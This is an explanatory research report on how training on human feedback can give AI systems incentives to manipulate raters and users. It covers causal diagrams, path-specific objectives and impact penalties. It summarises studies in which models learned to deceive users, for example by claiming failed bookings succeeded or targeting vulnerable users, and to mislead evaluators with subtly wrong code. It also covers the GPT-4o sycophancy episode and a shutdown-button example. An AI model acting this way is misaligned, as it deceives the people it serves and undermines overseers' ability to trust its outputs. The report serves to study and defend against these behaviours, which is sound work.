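The recommender that can either match a user's taste or show addictive content has no control incentive on the craving, because matching the user's taste is also optimal and does not need the craving. Whether the recommender intends to cause the craving depends on the reference set, the policies we compare it with. Suppose it always shows addictive content, and we compare it with a policy that always shows comedy. Comedy already satisfies the half of users who like it. If the other half, who prefer drama, were guaranteed to have the craving, always showing comedy would do as well as always showing addictive content. The recommender therefore intends to cause the craving in users who prefer drama. If we instead compare it with the policy that matches everyone's taste, it does not intend to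 cause the craving in anyone, because that policy earns the same reward without it.

The result of the formal test also depends on which nodes the diagram includes. In the two-answer example, the model does not intend to sway the rater under this test, because a swayed rater would give A a 0 instead of its usual 1. Suppose the diagram also has a node for how convinced the rater is by the answer they see, and the score equals that value, which is 2 for B and 1 for A. If A were guaranteed to convince the rater as fully as B does, it would also score 2. The model therefore intends to convince the rater but does not intend the false belief that makes B convincing.

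Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same problem in a version of the trolley problem, in which someone diverts a runaway trolley so that it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the person intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if one variable covers both, the person intends his death. They accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that the single variable is right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

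A system's beliefs are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test. The experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system's behaviour changes. They demonstrated this on GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised taking the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

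The test can also go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made GPT-4 give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

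Requiring intention is awkward for language models trained with a frozen reward model, because they can mislead a reader without meeting the definition of manipulation. The current reader's state has no path to the reward, so in a diagram of that objective the system cannot intend to influence the reader. It still gives B, which leaves the reader just as misled. Carroll and colleagues cite a looser standard from the philosopher Marcia Baron, under which a manipulator needs only to pursue some aim and be reckless about how they do it. A definition based on the effect on the person would not require intention at all.

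### What makes influence covert

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. A person who does not know about the influence cannot agree to it and may fail to resist it. But it is unclear what the person has to know. They might be unaware of how the system chooses its output, how its developers trained it, or even that an AI system is involved. Asking people whether they were aware of the influence is unreliable, since they can be wrong about how a system works and the question may lead them to answer yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts that more covert influence is on average more manipulative, but warns against linking the two too closely.

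In an online discussion of the argument above, one commenter objected that "covert" has no clear meaning that a recommender could optimise for or against. Any content could appeal to someone's biases, the commenter argued, so what counts as covert depends on the observer or on social norms. A researcher defending the argument replied that it requires only that training does nothing to avoid covert means, not that the system aims for covertness. The commenter was not convinced that there was a real distinction between using such means and not using them.

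The commenter instead proposed a definition based on *Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside, so that each side affects the other only through the blanket. A bacterium, for example, has a membrane with channels that control what comes in. Whatever it lets in through the channels is acceptable, but whatever pierces the membrane is not. For people, the blanket would be the senses and the way the mind interprets their input. Manipulation would be influence that bypasses the blanket.

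The researcher asked whether all information would then count as piercing the blanket, since anything a person reads changes their brain. The commenter said no, because people willingly let some information in. The researcher answered that this sounded like the difference between influence that goes through a person's rational deliberation and influence that bypasses it, and that "covert" was supposed to mean roughly the second kind. If the commenter could define that difference, they could define covert influence too. The researcher also doubted that the blanket added much. Honest and manipulative messages both arrive through the eyes and ears, and it is hard to define the blanket so that only the manipulative ones bypass it. The same difficulty arises in deciding which of a rater's beliefs are formed from evidence.

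Instead of drawing this boundary, one could check whether the influence still works once the person knows about it. In the earlier example with an adviser, a rater who had been warned about B stayed neutral and scored it 0, so B's influence depended on the rater not recognising it. An explanation that helps a rater understand a correct answer should work just as well if the rater knows it is meant to convince them. Graphic pictures on cigarette packets probably pass this test too, since smokers already know what they are for.

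But some objectionable influence would also pass this test. A user may read a full explanation of how a feed keeps people scrolling, wish to stop, and continue anyway. Carroll and colleagues suggest that influence people are aware of but do not agree to is coercion rather than manipulation. But they also describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable option, and this user can close the app.

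## What an incentive predicts about a trained model

If a diagram admits an incentive to influence raters, four conditions must hold before we can conclude that a model trained on their feedback will influence people. Real people must respond in a way that produces the incentive, since the diagram shows only that some causal model that fits it has one. Training must find the behaviour that the incentive favours. The gain from influence must be large enough to affect what the model learns. And the diagram must show the objective that training actually optimises.

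Studies of people are relevant to the first condition. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems were 5.9 percentage points more persuasive than 19 professional canvassers, so a model's output can strongly affect a person's state. The experiment with videos of a simulated car found that raters' beliefs had a small effect on their labels. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how well the tactics work. Neither measurement shows whether people would give higher ratings to outputs that use these tactics.

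### How far training gets

The definition of an instrumental control incentive concerns optimal policies, but training may produce a policy that is far from optimal. In the two-answer example, with a penalty of $\beta = 0.25$ for moving away from the starting model, training raised the share of the persuasive answer, B, from 10% to 86%. If the starting model gives B once in a million answers, the same training raises its share to only about 55 in a million, even though the scores and the incentive are the same.

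Even this calculation assumes that training finds the best policy under the penalty. But training reinforces only answers that the model produces. With 31,000 prompts and one answer to each, the second starting model has about a 3% chance of producing B even once.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula for a fixed reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, and each possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $M_0$ its average over correcting answers, where $r$ is the reward. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

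$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{p\,M_1 + (1-p)\,M_0}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the starting model nearly always gives the same kind of answer. A model that nearly always gives the factual answer, whatever the user believes, therefore drifts very little.

The sign of the change depends on $M_1 - M_0$, and it can flip as training gets heavier. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 6, so agreeing answers average 0.06. If half of the answers agree at the start, light training with $\beta = 10$ lowers that share to 48%. Heavier training with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 65%, because the exponential gives more weight to the rare high scores. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would wrongly conclude that heavier training also reduces agreement.

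The same formula shows why the size of an incentive matters. If B scored only 0.01 points more than the accurate answer, training with $\beta = 1$ would raise its share from 10% to 10.1%. With $\beta = 0.0025$, the share would again reach 86%. The diagram does not show the size of this score difference, and Everitt and colleagues leave how to quantify an agent's degree of influence to future work.

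### Mechanism nodes

A diagram can also misstate what training optimises. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes checking this by adding a second layer to the graph. Each ordinary variable gets a *mechanism node* representing the rule that computes the variable from its causes. An arrow from one mechanism node to another means that changing the first rule would change the second, if all other rules stayed fixed and the system could adapt.

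In the paper's example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, it will switch to going left. The mouse's decision rule therefore has an incoming arrow from the rule that places the cheese. It also has one from the rule for slipping, since the mouse would switch if the ice usually carried it the wrong way.

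These arrows identify the decision and the objective. The mouse's choice is a decision because the rule behind it adapts to the choice's consequences. The experimenter can distinguish the objective from a means to it by breaking the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that the mouse's position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

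Kenton and colleagues define an agent as, roughly, a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. A thermostat would keep doing the same thing if someone swapped its heater for a cooler, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, in most reinforcement learning, the training process adapts to its rewards, but a finished policy with fixed weights generally does not.

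An incentive predicts which behaviour training selects, but it may be a poor guide to how the finished model would react to new circumstances. If people stopped falling for answer B after training ended, a model with fixed weights could keep giving it.

Mechanism nodes also formalise the earlier argument for treating a network's internals, rather than its answer, as the decision. The diagram has an arrow from the raters' rule to the mechanism for the internals, but none to the mechanism that turns the internals into text. Kenton and colleagues add that whether a variable is labelled a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the diagram has no node for the internals, the mechanism for the answer covers the whole network. Retraining changes that mechanism, so the answer is the decision.

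The method exposed a problem in the content recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks. The diagram by Everitt and colleagues has no directed path from posts through influenced opinions to predicted clicks, so the path criterion rules out an incentive to influence opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that if designers trained the predictor on past users' clicks, it reflects how posts changed those users. Had people reacted to posts differently, the predictor would have learned different values, and the recommender would have learned to show different posts.

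The mechanism graph therefore has a path from the rule for influenced opinions, through the rule for predicted clicks, to the rule for choosing posts. Kenton and colleagues say one can interpret this as goal-directed influence on the user, even though the ordinary diagram shows no incentive. A frozen reward model has the same hidden dependence, because if B had not swayed past raters, the model would have learned to score B at 0. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the graphical criteria only when no mechanism other than a decision's has an incoming arrow.

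Developers would have to retrain a language model under altered feedback to run these tests on it, so in most cases the mechanism graph will come from a thought experiment. The method's proofs also assume that an agent finds the best response to every change. The method can correct a diagram of the objective, but experiments are needed to determine whether real training gets near the optimum.

### Language models trained on simulated users

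In such experiments, a model that *acts on an incentive* can look like one that *learns a reward error*. The first earns reward during training by changing a person's state, and would lose that gain if the state were held fixed. The second is trained on feedback that favours a bad answer even when the answer changes no one's state.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both groups, and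 repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. This was live feedback because the users rated the current model's own replies.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket with a tool that always fails | Hiding the failure, which the user cannot see | Incentive acted on, through the user's beliefs |
| Advising a user who is unsure about a risky act | Persuading the user to go ahead, after which they enjoy it | Incentive acted on, through the user's choices |
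| Talking to a user who wants to continue a harmful habit | Encouraging the habit | Mostly a reward error |
| Answering political questions | Agreeing with the user | Mostly a reward error |

The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds. In the booking setting, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk users out of the trip. If the user had known about the failure, the false claim would have earned no reward. In the last two settings, the user already wanted encouragement or agreement, and the model only had to provide it.

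Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming*. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person, such as changes in values, though they accept that either term could describe some of their cases mathematically.

The experiment is good evidence that training can find a manipulative strategy that earns reward, even when the starting model rarely misbehaves and the only exploration is random sampling. It is much weaker evidence that real people would reward such strategies, because the researchers built the reward into the simulation. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky advice had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of users responding this way would be enough to cause harm.

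They tested that argument in the setting about harmful habits. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage these vulnerable users and give the rest appropriate advice. This is the response incentive from the earlier example, in which a system that could see each rater's type gave B to 20 raters in 1,000. When the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, the model learned to target users who liked red, and learned this faster than when the profiles described the vulnerable users as gullible. When both groups opened with identical messages, the model could only tell them apart later in the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

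Replacing up to 75% of the training data with ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm. Using another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter caught less reliably. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often gave the trained models scores similar to the original model's, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ.

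In longer conversations, crediting early replies with later ratings adds paths through the user's state, so a diagram would suggest more opportunities for influence. In exploratory runs of up to 10 steps, however, Williams and colleagues saw no significant increase in harm over runs of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. The result would also be consistent with the extra paths giving the model little benefit.

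The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even while planning to deceive them. Because written reasoning may not match the computation that produces an answer, they draw no firm conclusion about whether the model intended to manipulate. Training Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters produced similar behaviour, but all the models were small ones from 2024, and no real users took part.

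### Feedback from real people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) did use human evaluators. The researchers trained models with what they describe as standard practices, then compared evaluators' judgements with known correct answers before and after training. On a programming task, the trained models wrote partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators devised. The programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually check for.

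The trained models therefore misled the people who judged them. If a frozen reward model scored the answers during training, as is standard, the models learned an error in that reward model, which scored programs that only looked correct as highly as programs that were correct. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the individual paid rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share.

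Shapira and colleagues measured how common one such error is. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored the replies with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

They next had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the chosen reply more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where the reward favoured agreement, and more likely to correct the mistake on the others. No person read the replies, so the increased agreement is due to an error in the reward and cannot be the result of the model acting on an incentive.

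How the error got into the labels is less clear. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer answers that sound supportive, or may share the user's misconception. In both cases the answer matches a preference or belief the rater already had. A third possibility, shown in the two-answer example, is that the answer persuades the rater of something false. We can't tell these explanations apart from the labels alone, but recording what raters believed before they read each answer would help. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt towards agreement is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

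The best-documented case in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It initially assessed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

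This looks mostly like a reward error. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which requires only that people like agreement. It does not say whether the ratings trained a separate reward model, so its account does not rule out an incentive to influence users. The objective in a diagram can also differ from the real one. Here the reward combined many signals, and a diagram with a single node for "user satisfaction" or "correctness" would have missed the change in their relative weights.

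In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Correcting this needs care, because rewarding each reply for the user's later satisfaction would bring back the causal path from reply to reward through the user's state.

Users' reactions had a more direct effect on the decision to release the update. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the model because of the users' positive response. This is the selection between whole models described earlier, and a company that repeats it for every update favours models that leave users in a mood to approve.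 OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user tests look good.

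## Path-specific objectives: leaving out effects that pass through the human

When training rewards a model for swaying people, developers can try to correct the reward or filter the training data, or they can keep the reward and change which effects of the model's actions count towards it. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent only on the effects that do not pass through a chosen part of the world, such as a user's preferences. The agent may still change that part, but doing so no longer affects its training score.

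### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle, meaning it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. The paper gives five reasons why a part of the world may be subtle.

| Reason | Why a reward is hard to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
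| Not ordered | The possible states have no ethical ranking, or it would be wrong to write one down | A user's political views |
| Vague | A ranking may exist, but we do not trust designers to describe it | A healthy amount of time to spend on an app |
| Unenforceable | Changing the state can switch off the penalty for changing it | The code that computes the reward |
| Illegal | The law forbids rewarding influence on the state | The market price of an asset |
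| Structural | Designers leave it out on purpose, to keep roles separate | A judge who applies the law and ignores the political consequences |

In the two-answer example, the developer can't use ratings to penalize misleading influence on the rater's state. The developer could tell raters to take points off any answer that misleads them, but a rater misled by answer B wouldn't know to do so.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which states are delicate is a complicated ethical choice. In a simulated recommender, they treat users' preferences as delicate but not users' loyalty to the platform, because they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. Someone who worries about compulsive use might want to protect loyalty too. The diagram doesn't determine which of the two is delicate, since both lie on paths from the recommendations to the clicks. Removing the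 incentive to influence a delicate state protects people only if the state is also stable, meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm.

### Effects along chosen paths

The method uses a concept from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. Pearl describes a drug that gives some patients headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer is considering removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still work.

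The manufacturer needs to know how each patient would respond to the drug while taking the amount of aspirin they would have taken without the drug. This question is a nested counterfactual. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin would not answer it, because some patients take aspirin for other reasons and would do so anyway. The corresponding question about feedback is how a person would score an answer if reading it had not changed them.

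A *path-specific effect* generalises this to any set of paths. The modeller picks a baseline value for the cause and a set of arrows to keep, then recomputes each variable in turn. The kept arrows carry the new values, and the others carry the values the baseline would have produced. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) describes this as "turning the treatment off" along the other paths.

Pearl illustrates the procedure with a graph of four variables, which we can read as follows. A joke in an answer affects the rater's mood and the rater's belief in the answer. Mood affects both belief and score, and belief affects the score. Suppose we want the effect of the joke along the single path joke → mood → belief → score. Holding mood or belief constant would block that path, so we have to control what each variable receives:

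1. We compute the mood that the joke produces.
2. We compute belief from that mood, but as if the text contained no joke.
3. We compute the score from that belief, but with the mood the rater would have had without the joke.

The difference between this score and the score without the joke is the path-specific effect.

### The objective

A path-specific objective applies this to an agent's decision and keeps every path except those that pass through the delicate state. For a system that learns from human feedback, the calculation has four steps:

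1. The designer chooses a baseline action $\bar d$.
2. A causal model gives $H_{\bar d}$, the state the person would have been in after the baseline action.
3. For each action $d$ that the agent could take, the model gives $U_{d,\,H_{\bar d}}$, the score for $d$ from a person in that state.
4. Training favours the action with the highest such score.

Strictly, the path-specific effect is $U_{d,\,H_{\bar d}} - U_{\bar d}$. The second term is the same for every action, so dropping it does not change which action is best.

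The agent has no instrumental control incentive on the human state under this objective. Step 2 computes the state without using the agent's decision, so replacing it with the state that another decision would produce cannot change the score. In the diagram, the objective deletes the arrow from $D$ to $H$, which removes the path $D \to H \to U$. The incentive analysis applies to this edited diagram because it contains the utility that the agent maximises. In the world, the person who reads the answer still reacts to it.

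When the agent acts repeatedly, it can also influence the person indirectly, so deleting the arrows from its actions to the person is not enough. For example, a recommender might persuade a user to turn on notifications, which might change the user's habits. Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide the world at each time step into a delicate state and a robust state, and also delete the arrows from the robust state to the delicate state from the current step onwards. To judge an action, they assume that later actions will follow the policy the agent currently expects to use. They can then analyse one decision at a time, so the single-decision theorem applies.

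### The baseline decides the answer

In the two-answer example, the best answer under a path-specific objective depends on whether the baseline is the accurate answer, A, or the persuasive one, B.

| Where the rater's state comes from | Score for A | Score for B | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer the model gives (ordinary training) | 1 | 2 | B |
| Baseline A, so always neutral | 1 | 0 | A |
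| Baseline B, so always swayed | 0 | 2 | B |

With baseline A, training favours the accurate answer. With baseline B, it favours the persuasive answer by 2 points, compared with 1 point under ordinary training. Both objectives remove the control incentive on the rater's state, but the one with baseline B still produces a model that misleads everyone who reads its answers.

Subtracting the effect of persuasion from the ordinary score doesn't avoid the choice of baseline, because it can favour a different answer from keeping only the direct effect. Moving from A to B has a total effect of +1, but changing only the answer (the direct effect) or only the rater's state (the indirect effect) lowers the score by 1. Subtracting the indirect effect from the total gives +1 − (−1) = +2, which favours B. Keeping only the direct effect gives −1, which favours A.

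These two methods agree when the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. Here they add up to −2 instead of +1, because B scores well only with a swayed rater and A only with a neutral one. Pearl proved that, in general, the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the *reverse* change. The indirect effect of going back from B to A is −2, so the total effect is −1 − (−2) = +1.

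So the designer who subtracted the indirect effect of moving from A to B was using baseline B without realising it. The result, +2, is the difference between B and A for a rater who is already swayed.

### Three ways to set the baseline

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the state that the person would have been in.

| Method | How it sets the human state | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
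| Policy baseline | Simulates what would have happened under a trusted policy | A good simulation of the whole system, including the person |
| State baseline | Assumes a rule for how the state drifts | Knowledge of how the state tends to change |
| Fixed state | Keeps the state at a recorded value | A record of the state, and little expected change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two heuristics. A designer who uses a policy baseline has to decide which policy to trust, which is hardest when the method would be most useful. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, would ideally compare a recommender with a user who had access to all content and full control over how their tastes developed. No such user exists, so they approximate this with a recommender that shows random items.

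In the two-answer example, training favours B if the baseline policy chooses between the answers at random. If the baseline gives B with probability $q$, the rater is swayed with probability $q$, so A scores $1 - q$ on average and B scores $2q$. B wins if $q$ is above 1/3. A random baseline has $q = 1/2$, so A scores 0.5 and B scores 1. A designer who knew that the accurate answer was the right baseline could use it, but would then hardly need the objective to find that answer. The method is more useful when the designer has a safe but mediocre default, such as a short factual reply, and wants training to improve on it without using influence.

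The baseline must also not depend on anything the current action affects, since that would restore the path through the person. It must not depend on the policy being trained either, because the standard proofs that training converges would then no longer apply.

The two-answer example illustrates the second condition. If the baseline is the model's own current behaviour, a model that initially gives B less than a third of the time learns to always give A, while a model that initially gives B more often learns to always give B with the same objective.

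An earlier proposal, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, does use the agent's own behaviour as the baseline. Behaviour counts as optimal if the agent could not do better while treating the ignored variable as given. In its example, an AI can make 10 paperclips, after which people press its shutdown button. It can also shut down immediately, press the button itself and then shut down, or destroy the button and make 9 paperclips. If nobody presses the button, the AI earns 1 for each paperclip. If somebody does, it earns 10 for shutting down immediately, 5 for pressing the button itself, and 0 for the other two actions.

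The objective ignores the AI's effect on the button, so no single action is optimal. If the AI makes 10 paperclips, the button gets pressed, and an AI that takes this as given would earn more by shutting down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and making paperclips would earn more. The only optimal behaviour is to do each half of the time, which earns 5 on average. As intended, the AI has no reason to destroy the button, but it also shuts down half of the time when nobody has asked it to.

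### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the objective with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. On the long route, the ice cream melts before the agent arrives, so the agent gets only a small reward. The short route is faster, but a person is standing on it next to a river, and the agent can push the person into the water.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
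|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The agent is rewarded only for ice cream, but the person's position affects how the agent can get it. A standard agent barges the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. To measure how good this behaviour is, the paper also calculates an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives the standard agent −1.

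The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and uses a fixed-state baseline, so it evaluates each action as if the person stayed where they are. The short way then earns nothing, even if the agent barges, because in this calculation the person is still on the path afterwards. The agent takes the long way and gets 1 on both measures. Its lower reward is intended, since the reward leaves out something the designers care about.

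| Agent | Behaviour | Reward | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the long way, or the short way if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The paper points out that a penalty for barging would also work here. The oracle return is that penalty, and the example is simple so that readers can check the result against it. The path-specific objective is meant for states where nobody can specify such a penalty.

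The last row shows how the agent responds to changes it did not plan. Its random actions sometimes make it barge the person by accident. Its two returns differ by 0.53, and each accident adds 11 points to the difference, which implies that accidents happened in about 5% of runs. Once the person is in the river, the agent evaluates its options with the person there, so it takes the short way and earns 10. If it had still taken the long way after an accident, its oracle return would have been about 0.5 instead of 0.9. The path-specific agent therefore responds to the delicate state but does not plan to change it.

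The method in *MONA* credits each action only for the current step. It would also prevent barging, which is rewarded only later, unless the overseer approved of it. But it removes the incentive to influence any later state, delicate or not, and relies on the overseer's approval to reward useful preparation. A path-specific agent can still plan many steps ahead through the robust state. With baseline A, it would also avoid giving B in a single reply, which *MONA* does not prevent.

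### Current state or initial state

A designer who uses a fixed-state baseline must also decide when to record the state. Farquhar and colleagues define the method with the current state, but also suggest the initial state as an example. The barging agent adapts after an accident only because its baseline is the current state. If the baseline were the person's initial position, the agent would expect to gain nothing from the short way even when the person was in the river, and would take the long way.

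In the two-answer example, the current state is a worse baseline than the initial state. Suppose the model gives B once by accident and the rater stays swayed for all later questions. With the current state, A now scores 0 and B scores 2, so the model keeps giving B. With the initial state, A still scores 1 and B still scores 0, so the model goes back to A, although the rater now thinks A is wrong. Using the current state lets the barging agent take a path that happens to be clear, but it also lets a model exploit a person who is already misled.

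The initial state has a different drawback. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. As he is now, Bob would never want to see them. If the system shows them to him, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and always wants to see them, but he returns to his original outlook if the system stops showing them.

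Suppose the system's reward at each step is Bob's current judgement. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so if there are more than two steps, the best policy is to convert him. If Bob's initial outlook instead determines the reward at every step, the best policy is never to show him conspiracy theories. In this example his outlook affects only his judgements, so this reward is equivalent to a path-specific objective with the initial state as the baseline.

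But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the system, the same objective favours showing him conspiracy theories forever, even though he would lose interest without them. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. A more ordinary example of theirs is a therapy chatbot that records the values of a user called Charlie and is then trained to satisfy them. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking when his values were recorded, the chatbot would probably encourage them, even if he would later have come to question them.

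The paper also points out that the same numbers could describe a case where the influence seems good, such as someone who hates piano lessons at first, comes to love them, and would lose interest again if the lessons stopped. Whether the person's initial or later outlook should count depends on facts about the situation that the mathematics leaves out. The researchers compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change, and found that each one either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that it often recommended doing nothing.

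### Losing useful influence

A path-specific objective can also remove the incentive for useful influence. In the earlier case, a correct but surprising answer scores 1 with an explanation and 0 without one. If the rater's belief is the delicate state and the unexplained answer is the baseline, the objective scores the explained answer as if the rater still disbelieved it. Both versions then get 0, so training gives the model no reason to explain the answer.

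Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found both the benefit and the drawback in two small games. In the first, a player is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. An opponent wants to attack only a weak player, but sees only whether the player defends or retreats. The player gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 point for acting according to its type, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak.

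Without any safeguard, the player learned to always defend. Defending makes a weak player look strong, so it avoids an attack and gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 1 it would get by retreating. To apply a path-specific objective, the researchers removed the player's influence on the opponent's decision during training. The player then had an incentive only to act according to its type, so it retreated when weak and no longer deceived the opponent.

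In the second game, the player sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to a partner, who bets on the number. The player usually gains when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. All of its reward depends on influencing the partner. When the objective left out this influence, every signal was equally good, so the player learned nothing, not even to report the number honestly.

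The researchers' alternative, *shielding*, starts from a policy known to be honest and accepts a better-scoring policy only if it passes a check for deception. This produced honest and effective play in both games. But the check tests every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games. The researchers also kept the other party's strategy fixed.

A path-specific objective can also remove only some of the effects that pass through the human. If answer B works only by combining selective facts with a confident tone, a designer could keep the path through beliefs that come from evidence and remove the path through beliefs that come from tone. With a baseline in which the tone has no effect, B would score 0, while an explanation that worked through evidence would keep its point. Someone must still decide which beliefs come from evidence, and a true but one-sided set of facts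 would still earn the point.

### Penalties for changing the person

A more direct way to protect people is to penalise the system for changing them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study such impact penalties for agents that might damage their surroundings. At each step, the agent receives

$$r - \beta \cdot d(s;\, s'),$$

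where $r$ is the ordinary reward, $d$ measures how far the actual state $s$ is from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A path-specific objective uses the baseline differently. It replaces the person's actual state with the baseline state when calculating the reward, so the person's actual state has no effect on the result. A penalty depends on the actual state, so the person stays on a directed path from the agent's decision to its utility, and the agent has an incentive to keep the person close to the baseline.

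Two invented cases show the consequences. In the first, a friend has lent a user a telescope, and the user will take up astronomy unless something distracts them. The user asks an assistant an unrelated question, and the assistant gets a reward of 1 for an ordinary answer or 0.9 for a distracting one. In the second, a user asks about comets, and the assistant gets 1 for a lively answer or 0.8 for a dull one. Only the lively answer makes the user take up astronomy. In both cases, taking up astronomy counts as a change of preferences, and the penalty for differing from the baseline is 0.5.

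| Objective | Telescope: ordinary answer | Telescope: distracting answer | Comets: lively answer | Comets: dull answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, compared with the user's starting preferences | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Penalty, compared with what would have happened without the assistant | 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |

A penalty relative to the starting preferences gives the assistant an incentive to distract the user from a hobby that the assistant had nothing to do with. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. Their example is an agent in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) tests for interference by removing the task reward, leaving only the penalty, and checking whether the agent would still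 do something other than the default. In the telescope case it would, since distracting the user avoids the penalty.

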